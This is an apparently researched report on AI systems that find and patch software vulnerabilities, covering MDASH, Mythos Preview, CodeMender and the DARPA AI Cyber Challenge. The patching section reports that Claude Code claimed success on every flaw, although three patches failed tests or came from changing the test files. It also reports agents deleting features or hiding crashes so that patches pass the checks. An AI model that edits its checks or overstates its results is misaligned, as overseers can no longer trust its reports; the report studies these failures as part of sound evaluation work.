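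### What MDASH found

Microsoft tested MDASH on StorageDrive, a driver with 21 planted flaws that the company uses in job interviews for security researchers. Microsoft has never published the code, so it could not have been in the models' training data. MDASH found all 21 flaws and raised no false alarms. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those that survive years of review, and a test on a small driver is weak evidence of how many false alarms MDASH would raise across millions of lines of code.

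A second test used old versions of two heavily reviewed Windows components. MDASH found 96% of the 28 flaws that Microsoft had confirmed in one of them over five years, and all seven in the other. With only seven flaws, a system that finds 65% of such flaws would still find all of them about one time in twenty. The specialised agents also come from studying past vulnerabilities, which would inflate these results if the test cases were among those studied. Microsoft warns that the figures do not predict how many future flaws MDASH will find.

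The new discoveries are better evidence. Microsoft's security update of 12 May 2026 listed 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities that its engineers found with MDASH in Windows networking and login code. Four were critical, meaning an attacker could use them to run programs on someone else's machine. These discoveries show that the method works on mature code, but nobody knows how many flaws it missed.

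MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The next best entry at the time scored 83.1%. In the standard version of the test, the system receives the flawed source code and a general description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. A real scan starts without a description, so CyberGym mostly tests the final step of a scan, proving that a flaw exists. Of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code, 82% had vague descriptions that named no function or file.

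### Small models and isolated code

Once a harness has narrowed the search to one function, the model may not need to be very capable. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tested this in April 2026 on two flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he reports giving eight small or cheap models the relevant code and some background. Each model answered in a single call, without tools.

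All eight models found the first flaw, in the FreeBSD operating system, where a function copied data from the network without checking that it would fit. The smallest model uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, to process each piece of text. The second flaw, in OpenBSD, was much harder because several mistakes that look harmless separately combine through an arithmetic overflow. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole chain, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust.

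A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 runs wrongly reported a vulnerability. At that rate, a scanner run on each of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would wrongly flag more than 23,000 of them. Most files look less suspicious than a function that recently had a serious flaw, so the real number would be lower, but even a 1% error rate would produce 350 false alarms.

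Commenters on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* raised this problem and the more basic one that finding a flaw in a million lines of code is different from recognising it in an extract somebody has already chosen. Fort concedes that the results are an upper limit on what the models could do in a full scan, because the models were given extracts and hints, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound behavior". AISLE has a commercial interest in the conclusion that the system matters more than the model, because it sells such a system. Its *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* uses the test as marketing.

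Fort answered the objection about isolation with a second experiment. *System Over Model* describes nano-analyzer, a very simple scanner that reads whole files. One model call writes a briefing on the file, a second looks for flaws, and several more try to refute each finding, using a text search of the rest of the code. The models cannot run programs or choose what to read next, and each file takes about a minute, so the work is almost entirely bounded.

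Three models took part in both experiments on the FreeBSD flaw. The table gives the number of correct answers in three attempts.

| Model | Flawed function alone | Repaired function alone | Flawed file, full scanner | Repaired file, full scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The scanner stopped GPT-OSS-20B from raising false alarms about the repaired code. It also missed the real flaw in three of nine attempts, though the models always found it when they saw the function alone. Either the models overlooked the flaw among the file's 1,653 lines or the later calls rejected a correct finding.

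Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. The scan took ten hours, and the weekend's experiments cost less than $100 in total. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with help from coding assistants and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of the other bugs, and the project's security team was still investigating the memory error.

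Cheap models can find new flaws in important code without anyone telling them where to look. But the share of false alarms among the experiment's hundreds of findings is unknown, and more capable assistants helped with the final selection. Nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and Fort expects it to miss most complex logic errors.

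### Better models or better harnesses

The Firefox results seem to be strong evidence that the model matters most. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), this was over ten times the number found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The number of serious flaws rose just as steeply, from 14 to 180.

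But the harness changed too. Anthropic's researchers ran the earlier scan of nearly 6,000 files themselves. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing systems. Its engineers watched early runs with Opus 4.6 and adjusted the instructions, then started many runs in parallel, each with one target file. They added Mythos Preview only after this pipeline was working. Mozilla credits both the better model and the better harness, and readers can't tell from its figures how much each contributed.

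Carlini and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grading the worst crash from each run on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and only one above them. Mythos Preview caused 595 on the lowest two, a handful on the next two, and ten on the top step, where an attacker would have full control of the program. With the same set-up, Mythos Preview therefore caused a little over twice as many basic crashes and far more of the most serious ones. If Firefox resembles those projects, much of its twelvefold increase came from Mozilla's harness and the effort behind it.

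CyberGym provides some evidence that the harness helps. Rathod (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 83% on a single attempt and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. MDASH beat both using models anyone could buy. Those models may have been stronger than Opus 4.6, though, and MDASH's score comes from a different set-up than the other two. Set-ups matter a great deal on this benchmark. Despite the 67% reported for Opus 4.6, Anthropic had in late 2025 described the older Opus 4.5 as close to solving all of CyberGym's tasks.

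In an August 2026 post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, the security researcher Niels Provos described an experiment that kept the same harness and changed the model. The harness is a finite-state machine in which people define the states, such as analysing code or building a test, and the permitted moves between them. An orchestrator model chooses the next state. It never reads the source code and relies on a journal in which the other runs record what they tried and found. Every run starts with an empty context and reads what it needs from disk.

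Provos first tried the harness on the OpenBSD flaw, which he knew well because he had added the faulty code in 1998. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the flaw by reading the code but did not demonstrate it. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it produced a working demonstration, and used the experience to improve the harness. Later runs found unreported flaws in four widely used open-source projects. With GLM 5.1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, the harness found an unreported flaw that was 18 years old. A smaller version of the Qwen model could not run the workflow.

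This kind of harness seems to require a minimum level of ability from the model, and several models on general sale in 2026 exceeded it. The experiment cannot rank those models, because Provos gave them different programs to search. He also helped with some of the final demonstrations and used a stronger model, Opus 4.7, to judge how serious the GLM finding was.

Mozilla's history suggests that the harness and the model depend on each other. Its earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced too many false alarms to be useful. Those models only read the code, whereas the later harness let models write and run tests. Such a harness helps only if the model is good enough to write a useful test, because without one the only evidence of a bug is the model's opinion. Mozilla found that once the pipeline existed, swapping models was easy and improved every stage. Anthropic had earlier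 used Opus 4.6 to find serious flaws with standard tools and no custom harness, so a strong model can also make up for a simple setup.

Searches are now cheap enough for defenders to repeat often. Investigating one codebase with Provos's harness costs about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the famous one. Search has become so cheap that repair lags far behind it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

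### Flaws that fall between the pieces

A search that goes file by file can still find flaws that involve several files if the harness only tells each run where to start and doesn't limit what it may read. One flaw that MDASH found, in the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections, involved six source files. Two parts of the program each treated the same block of memory as their own, and both released it. The best clue was another place in the code that handled the same situation correctly, and MDASH's agents could compare the two because they had an index of the whole codebase. Mozilla's runs each had one target file, yet they found a 15-year-old flaw that depended on distant parts of the browser.

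Finding flaws that cross from one repository to another takes more preparation. A library may be safe for most programs but dangerous for one that passes it data from strangers. Cloudflare's harness keeps a map of which programs use which libraries. When it confirms a flaw in a library, a tracing run uses the map to create new search tasks in every program that an attacker might reach through the flaw. This requires an accurate map, which Cloudflare can make because it controls all the code. No one can see all of the world's open-source software and the products that contain it.

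Several minor flaws can also add up to a serious one. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare says Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds exploit chains*, earlier models found many of the same individual bugs as Mythos Preview but failed to connect them. A weaker model searching piece by piece might therefore report each bug as unimportant and leave the dangerous combination in place. Defenders can reduce this risk by fixing bugs without waiting for proof that they are exploitable. Mozilla does this for serious memory errors and also fixes many moderate and minor ones.

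Errors that cause no crash are harder mainly because findings are difficult to verify automatically, not because the search is difficult to divide. A program may show one customer another customer's bill without crashing or triggering a report from AddressSanitizer. Kim names two classes that remain difficult: side channels, which leak secrets through details such as a program's response time, and failures to follow a formal specification. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes fixed sequences of AI tasks that are very effective at finding ways around login and access checks. GitHub's researchers still verify the results by hand, so each finding takes much more work to confirm than a crash.

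Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more optimistic. It says that Mozilla's engineers have found no category or complexity of flaw that humans can find and Mythos Preview cannot. Their judgement carries weight because they have long studied expert attacks on Firefox. But a model that can find every kind of flaw may still miss many individual flaws. Jones and colleagues estimate that a single run of their original scanner found only about half of the bugs that repeated runs uncovered, and mostly the simpler ones. If each run had an independent 50% chance of finding each bug, five runs would find 97% of them. But Cloudflare's repeated scans keep finding new bugs, which suggests that some are much less likely than others to be found in any one run.

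A design fault may show up only as a series of separate bugs. Security researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla changed the browser so that nobody could alter those objects, instead of repairing each escape route. It later saw in its logs that the AI models had tried such tampering many times and failed. A scanner that reports one flaw at a time would have produced many correct reports about the old design. Cloudflare's harness can group reports that share a cause, but someone still has to decide to change how a browser works, which affects far more code than any one report covers.

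### Whether such a pipeline is narrow

MDASH is a narrow system no matter how general its models are, because it only searches for flaws and proposes repairs. The same is true of nano-analyzer and the harnesses at Anthropic and Cloudflare.

Their abilities nevertheless come largely from general AI. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and that these skills followed from improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. So a society that wanted the best scanners would still need someone to build powerful general models, with whatever risks that brings. AISLE's results weaken this point for simple memory errors, where small models are often enough. Microsoft has also trained a model specifically for security work and hopes to use it for some of MDASH's steps. The dependence on general models remains for the subtle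 flaws that only the strongest models found in 2026.

In practice, these systems are narrow because each run is limited. Anthropic's container has no internet access, and Yan advises teams to keep passwords for cloud services out of it too. A model that goes wrong there can waste money or file a false report, but it cannot directly reach a bank's servers.

The coordinating parts are less clearly narrow. In Cloudflare's harness, a run that finds something suspicious outside its task can start another run to investigate, and about 9% of tasks begin this way. Other runs look for neglected areas, create tasks to cover them and rewrite the instructions of tasks still in the queue. The orchestrator in the APNIC experiment also chooses its next step based on earlier results. Both systems revise their plans, which is part of what long-horizon agency means.

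They do so within tight limits. Cloudflare's harness works through a table of code areas and types of attack and limits the number of tasks per repository. Its longest scans take just over 14 hours. People choose which software to scan and decide whether to accept a repair. People also supply the tools and test environments that the models lack. By June 2026, Cloudflare's runs had added 25,472 entries to a "wishlist" of these, including one for a FreeBSD machine on which to confirm a flaw.

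## Writing a correct patch: fixed workflows against agents

When a confirmed flaw is ready for repair, the harness usually has a proof of vulnerability that can be used to test the patch. Few programming tasks come with such a convenient test, so repair looks well suited to bounded work, although a patch can pass the test and still be wrong.

### The repair loop

Most automatic repair systems follow the same loop. They start with the source code, a proof of vulnerability and a crash report, which usually includes a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running when the program failed. The system looks for the cause, changes the code and rebuilds the program. It then reruns the proof of vulnerability to check whether the crash is gone, and runs the project's tests to check whether everything else still works. If a step fails, the harness sends the error messages to the model for another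 attempt. The loop ends when a patch passes or time runs out.

Many of the flaws researchers use to test such systems come from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition the US defence research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025. One was in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A function counted the colons in a server's address, but it restarted each search from the beginning, so it kept finding the same colon and the program hung. The correct patch starts each search just after the previous colon.

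*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) calls a patch plausible if the program builds, the proof of vulnerability no longer works and the tests pass. A plausible patch can still be wrong. For example, if no test checked the number of colons, a patch that always returned zero would be plausible.

Finding the cause is often the hardest step to divide in advance, because the cause may be far from where the program crashed. With a fixed workflow, developers have to guess which code the model will need. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), by Team Atlanta, which won DARPA's competition, gives an example from the web server Nginx. The team had a coding tool attempt the same repair 20 times, and only five of the patches compiled. The model had not seen two short definitions elsewhere in the code. When the team supplied them, 18 of 20 patches compiled.

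*Prism* (2026) describes a repair system that splits the work among several teams of AI agents and searches the code in stages. The system fixed 13 of 21 competition flaws whose repair belonged somewhere not listed in the stack trace, and 64 of the other 71.

### From random edits to coding agents

Early repair programs worked by trial and error. GenProg, described in 2012, made small random edits to a program, kept the versions that passed more tests and combined them. If no test checks that a crashing feature works, this kind of search can delete the feature and accept the deletion as a repair. Later tools learned from past human patches or used logical analysis to propose better changes. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as effective for some kinds of bug but limited by brittle rules and a narrow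 range of possible patches.

Language models could propose much better changes, and by 2024 researchers disagreed about how much freedom to give them. SWE-agent let a model search, edit and run code in whatever order it chose. Agentless used a fixed sequence in which the model located the fault, wrote candidate patches and tested them. Agentless did well on the SWE-bench repair benchmark, which suggested that letting a model choose its own steps might not be worthwhile.

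Researchers have not used the labels "fixed workflow" and "agent" consistently. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* presents an adapted version of a system called AutoCodeRover as an agent for repairing security flaws, while Xu and colleagues classify the original AutoCodeRover as a largely fixed workflow. General coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have since overtaken both the workflows and the agents of the 2024 debate. These newer agents, which companies sell for all kinds of programming, can write their own search scripts.

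### Four designs on nineteen flaws

In March 2026, Xu and colleagues compared four designs on 19 flaws from the competition, all in Java programs. Each system received the source code, a proof of vulnerability, the project's tests and the code change that had introduced the flaw. The code change is a big hint that defenders often lack when they repair old flaws.

In the fixed workflow, ordinary code uses the stack trace to pick out suspicious functions, and the model returns corrected versions of them in a set format. The single agent has a short list of tools for searching, editing and testing, and decides when to use each one. The multi-agent system uses separate model calls to collect code, explain the cause, plan the repair, write it, test it and analyse failures. The general coding agent is Anthropic's Claude Code, which can run almost any command.

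The table shows how many of the 19 flaws each design repaired. It also gives the median number of tokens and median time for a successful repair with Claude Sonnet 4.5, calculated from the 17 flaws that at least two systems repaired. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.

| Design | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Sonnet 4.5 | Median tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
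| Fixed workflow | 12 | 10 | 37,000 | 12 minutes |
| Single agent | 12 | 13 | 95,000 | 9 minutes |
| Multi-agent system | 13 | 8 | 111,000 | 8 minutes |
| Claude Code | not tested | 16 | 179,000 | 6 minutes |

Claude Code repaired the most flaws, but the sample was only 19 flaws. With the same model, it repaired seven flaws that the fixed workflow missed, and missed one that the workflow repaired. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Claude Code also repaired five flaws that the single agent missed, and missed two that the single agent repaired. A split at least that uneven would happen about 45% of the time between equally good designs. The results give some reason to prefer an agent to a fixed workflow, but hardly any to prefer a general agent to one with a few well-chosen tools.

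The designs also had different strengths, and together they repaired at least 18 of the 19 flaws. Claude Code failed to repair one ZooKeeper flaw that all six other combinations of design and model repaired. It stopped after its first change without testing the patch against every proof of vulnerability.

Claude Code reported success on all 19 flaws. When Xu and colleagues ran the full tests themselves, in three cases the patched program failed tests or the agent had changed the test files. A harness therefore has to run the checks itself, on test files the agent cannot edit.

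Claude Code used about five times as many tokens as the fixed workflow but typically finished in half the time. It was faster partly because it built and tested the program less often than the other designs did, which may also explain its false reports of success. The agent's advantage came from choosing its own steps within a short run. None of its repairs in this comparison took longer than 12 minutes, so it never had to pursue a goal for days.

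In the multi-agent system, longer runs often meant that something had gone wrong. With GPT-5, eight of its 13 successful repairs took five model calls, the minimum. Three took between 42 and 60. The 60-call repair fixed the ZooKeeper flaw and took 53 minutes and about 586,000 tokens. The fixed workflow repaired the same flaw with the same model in 12 minutes, using fewer than 3,000 tokens. The multi-agent system failed on two of six flaws in the Tika project. In those runs, it kept fetching more code without settling on a cause.

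GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Team Atlanta tested newer ones in February 2026, combining five models with four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.3, Copilot did slightly better than OpenAI's own Codex. But all four are general coding agents, so we can't tell from this test whether a fixed workflow with the same models would have done as well.

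### Patches that pass every check and are still wrong

Xu and colleagues counted a flaw as repaired if the patch was plausible. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) also had experts read the patches. The study tested two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the 63 flaws in C and Java programs from the competition's final. MultiRetrieval is a minimal agent that searches the code and writes patches in a loop. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already an old model by 2026. Each had three runs per flaw and up to three attempts per run.

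The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 plausible patches and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57. This reversed the ranking, leaving Claude Code with 33 correct patches and MultiRetrieval with 31. Comparisons that rely on automatic checks alone, including the one by Xu and colleagues, could be misleading in the same way.

Some of the wrong patches suppressed the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, several flaws made a program loop forever on a malicious file, and the agents often capped the number of iterations instead of correcting the faulty condition that kept the loop going.

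Other patches were incomplete. In two programs, a memory-handling function left behind a reference to memory the program had already released. The agents fixed only the place where the crash occurred, not the function itself, so any other code that called it was still at risk.

A patch can also remove the flaw but break something else. One patch to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced wrong colours along the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that each pixel's colour depends on. The project's tests did not cover this.

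Team Atlanta used the same 63 flaws in its newer test. The best combinations of model and agent repaired about 45 correctly, up from Claude Code's 33. About 20% of their plausible patches were wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall improvement in less than a year is clear.

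The team sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, counting some more than once. The largest group, 55 patches, changed how the program normally behaves, while 38 treated only the symptom and 28 added a safety check that was too weak. Some errors came from choosing the wrong remedy. For a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library, many agents restricted a dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols when they should have disabled it. The reviewers disagreed about four patches, so expert judgement does not always settle whether a patch is correct.

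Models do worse at patching harder flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws that became public between March and May 2026, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Google Chrome. They chose flaws whose official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths. Depending on the run, the model had a single attempt, could use a checking tool, or could explore freely.

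Both models had a low success rate overall. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests. The researchers, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. That conclusion is too broad, because they picked flaws for their complexity. For simpler flaws, Team Atlanta's best combinations produced about four correct patches for every wrong one that passed the checks. But the experiment suggests that the error rate is higher for the most complicated repairs than for competition flaws.

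### Making the checks stricter

A harness can catch more of these errors by testing each patch on several inputs that trigger the flaw. A patch that blocks one route to the faulty code will often fail on an input that takes another. To keep the loop fast, some of the competition's systems tested each patch on a single input while the model was drafting it, then on more inputs before submitting it.

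If only one such input is available, fuzzing the patched program can produce others. Shellphish, one of the competing teams, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of the patches it submitted were correct. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a system that is right 80% of the time would get 11 out of 11 about one time in twelve. Zhang and colleagues suspect that strict filtering and the particular flaws involved also helped. Fuzzing is best at exposing incomplete repairs, and it would not detect a patch that made a program display a picture in the wrong colours.

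A second model can look for changes in behaviour that no test covers. Team Atlanta asked GPT-5.3 Codex to pick the best of several plausible patches that different agents had written for the same flaw. The chosen patches were nearly always at least as good overall as those of the best single agent. Three candidates were enough, and more did not reliably help. The team suggests that a patch that only hides a crash is easier to spot next to one that removes the cause. But choosing among candidates cannot help when all of them are wrong, and the reviewing model also makes mistakes. Mierczuk and colleagues averaged the grades of two models because the models differed systematically in how they judged their own work.

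The competition systems with the most accurate patches used one or more of these methods. Two of them got 16% and 21% of their submitted patches wrong, compared with 38% and 46% for the agents in the re-test. However, the systems differed in many other ways, and Zhang and colleagues did not test each method separately.

The way a harness selects patches can also favour bad ones. Team Atlanta's repair system, PatchIsland, used several agents with different designs and accepted the first plausible patch. Kim and colleagues noticed that some agents were quick because they took shortcuts, such as removing a function or making it return early. If all the agents had started together, the ones taking shortcuts would often have supplied the accepted patch. PatchIsland therefore tried the agents with the best record of correct patches first and turned to the others if those failed. The first agent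 produced 91% of the successful patches in the researchers' own tests.

Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* says the team began with a single agent to handle every kind of flaw, but that agent became brittle as they extended it. Several simpler agents were easier to maintain, and one could fail without stopping the rest. The team also told at least one of them not to remove features or hide errors by catching them too broadly. Patches still need to be checked despite such instructions. During the competition, PatchIsland submitted one that caught an error from a faulty data reader and returned an empty result without fixing the data reader.

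### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's repair agent, CodeMender, combines several of these checks. In October, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months, some in programs as large as 4.5 million lines. CodeMender uses a language model to compare the original and changed code for unintended effects, then corrects any it finds. According to SecurityWeek, people also reviewed every patch before submitting it. The 72 fixes show that an agent can write patches that maintainers want, but the count leaves out any patches the reviewers rejected.

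In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. Kilian and Ingram explain in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that when OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ project, it sends the crash details and relevant code to CodeMender. The agent explores several possible causes in parallel and writes a patch. The system then checks in an isolated environment that the program builds, the crash no longer occurs and the tests still pass. It sends nothing to projects that refuse AI-written code.

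The overall system is narrow, but it contains a capable agent. OSS-Fuzz determines when a repair is needed, each job begins with one crash, and the agent does not decide whether a project adopts its patch. Google's engineers still review each patch, although Kilian and Ingram call this a temporary measure for the test phase. They do not report how often the engineers reject a patch that has passed every automatic check, which would be the best evidence of whether Google can safely end this review.

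Google also began offering CodeMender to businesses in July. *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CodeMender confirms a flaw is exploitable by building and running attacks in an isolated environment that the customer controls. In the same week, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) announced a model specialised in finding, confirming and patching flaws. *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes further controls that Google was adding to its security agents by November.

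Google's newer general models may be stronger still. O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*, reports Google DeepMind's figure of 71.0% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the patching part of a benchmark called CWE-bench. Team Atlanta's best agents also repaired about 71% of their flaws, but on a different test, so the two scores aren't comparable. Google limited access to vetted defenders when it announced the model in October, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*.

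### Run length or the checker

In two tests, most failures were wrong patches that the automatic checks had accepted, which suggests that short runs are not the main obstacle to correct patches. In the re-test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code failed to produce a correct patch for 30 of the 63 flaws. In 20 of those cases, a wrong patch passed every automatic check, and in the other ten the checks rejected everything the agent tried. In Team Atlanta's newer test, the best combinations failed on about 18 flaws, and the checks had accepted a wrong patch for about 11 of them. Extra time would not have helped where a wrong patch was accepted, because the loop had already ended.

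PatchIsland's results in the competition suggest the same. For the flaws that the organisers had planted, which came with well-designed tests, 27 of its 28 plausible patches were correct. For flaws that the organisers had not intended, including some that were already in the software, there were no such tests, and only four of its 14 patches were correct. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing tests. The two groups of flaws may also differ in difficulty, but the gap is very large for a system that worked in the same way on both.

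Some failures had causes other than the checker. Seven of the Java flaws were not repaired by any system. Four of these were infinite loops, which give little information about where the fault lies. Repairing another required working out which text would make a search pattern extremely slow, and Zhang and colleagues think a specialised analysis tool would help more with this than further reasoning by a model. One failure was clearly due to a lack of time. Team Atlanta's system allowed 30 minutes for each flaw, and building the network-analysis program Wireshark took most of that. One of the team's agents repaired the flaw when it had enough time. A limit of a few hours would solve that problem without giving an agent a goal that lasts for weeks.

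Better models produce fewer wrong patches even when the checks stay the same. In the re-test, experts rejected 38% of Claude Code's plausible patches. For the best combinations of early 2026, the share was about 20%, and further progress may reduce it again. At 20%, however, if every one of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026 received a patch that passed the tests, about a thousand of those patches would be wrong.

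Expert review can catch many of those, but it costs far more than writing the patches. In the re-test, Claude Code's model use cost about $120 for all 63 flaws, while checking its patches took an expert a week, or about 45 minutes per plausible patch. At that rate, reviewing 5,087 patches would take one person nearly two years of work. A large company or a government could afford that, but the reviewers would have to understand thousands of unfamiliar parts of the code.

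An agent with more time could do some of this work itself, for example by studying a project's history, writing new tests and fuzzing its own patch. These are also bounded subtasks, and a harness can give them to separate runs that didn't write the original patch. Neither a longer run nor another test can make a decision that the project has never made, such as whether users still need a dangerous feature, so the harness has to ask a maintainer.

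## Running finding and patching together without people: the DARPA competition

Besides finding flaws and writing patches, a system that secures software by itself has to send each confirmed flaw for repair, divide money and machines among thousands of jobs, discard duplicates and keep working when something breaks. The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested all of this together in the summer of 2025. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, 42 teams entered, and each of the seven finalists received $2 million to improve its system over the next year. Once the final began, nobody could intervene in the systems' work.

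### The rules

The final lasted about 143 hours. The organisers released 53 challenge projects based on 28 real open-source programs, and up to eight projects ran at the same time. Systems had 12 hours to search all the code in some projects and six hours to search a recent change in others. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models.

The organisers did some of the preparation by supplying a working build for each program and, for 48 of the projects, test drivers (small programs that feed generated inputs into part of the software). The five projects without test drivers did not count towards the score.

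Zhang and colleagues, who studied the competition's database and the teams' code, explain how the scoring worked. A patch earned up to six points and a proof of vulnerability up to two, and both were worth half as much by the deadline. A team could also earn up to one point for judging whether a report from another tool described a real flaw. It could earn up to seven for correctly linking the proofs, patches and reports for the same flaw, but it lost points for wrong links. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of vulnerability from every team, so a patch that blocked only one route to a flaw was likely to fail.

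Errors also reduced a team's whole score for a project. A team lost almost nothing if 90% of its submissions were correct, 6% if 50% were, and 13% if 40% were. These figures fit a reduction of (1 − *r*)^4, where *r* is the share of correct submissions. This penalty is lenient compared with real software projects, where few maintainers would accept one wrong patch for every correct one.

### What the systems found

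Carney, who managed the competition for DARPA, reported in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the teams had found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the total to 63, so the teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. These figures combine the work of all seven systems, and the best single system found 43 flaws.

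The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, with patches for 11, all in Java programs. None of the six flaws in C programs had a patch. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten open-source projects, 12 of them patched, and every team had found at least one. As with MDASH, finding these flaws is better evidence of practical use than finding planted ones.

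DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Carney's slides show that a "task" is any successful submission, including a proof of vulnerability or a verdict on a report, so this is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they patched. Much of that money paid for several systems to do the same work. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and had 19 successful patches, or about $2,100 per patch.

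### Three designs

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, won by running many methods side by side. Several modules search for flaws in different ways and share useful inputs, and eight agents of different designs can write patches. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the ordinary program that coordinates them. Each challenge project gets its own copy of this program on separate machines, so a failure in one project does not stop the others. The program builds the software and divides the project's budget by fixed rules, with about a quarter of the money for AI models going to patches. It reruns every proposed proof of vulnerability, groups crashes by stack trace, requests patches only for crashes that look new, and submits matching results together.

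Buttercup, from Trail of Bits, came second with a simpler design. Its engineers divided the work into well-defined steps in advance and used language models only where conventional tools were weak. Fuzzers did most of the searching, and models helped by writing small programs to generate promising inputs. For repairs, four agents worked in sequence to explain the bug's cause, choose a strategy, write the patch and learn from failures. The team used only models that answer without reasoning at length first. It believed mid-tier models were enough if people had divided the problem well.

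Theori's RoboDuck came third and gave agents the largest role. Most of the other systems relied heavily on fuzzing, but RoboDuck could go from reading code to demonstrating a flaw without it. Theori (2025) explains that conventional analysis and language models first list suspected flaws, which can number in the tens of thousands. Most are false alarms, including about 99.9% of those from one conventional tool. A model call therefore rates each suspected flaw for about a tenth of a cent, and an agent investigates the top fifth for about 50 cents each. For 20,000 suspected flaws, this would cost about $2,020, compared with $10,000 if an agent investigated them all. Other agents then try to trigger each remaining flaw while a patching agent starts on the repair.

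Even RoboDuck is a collection of bounded subtasks. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent's work to finding a way through a maze where any turn may lead to a dead end, and recommends replacing one large maze with several small ones. For example, the agent that writes triggering inputs cannot browse the source code, so it sends questions to another agent, which has a few special search tools and no general command line. An ordinary Python program schedules all the jobs. The three designs therefore differ mainly in how much freedom a model has within each step, and none has an agent in charge of the whole project.

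| System | Final score | Points lost for errors | Planted flaws found | Correct submissions | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 0.4 | 43 | 91% | $103,300 |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 0.6 | 28 | 89% | $39,600 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 16.3 | 34 | 44% | $31,800 |

### Why the scores do not settle which design is better

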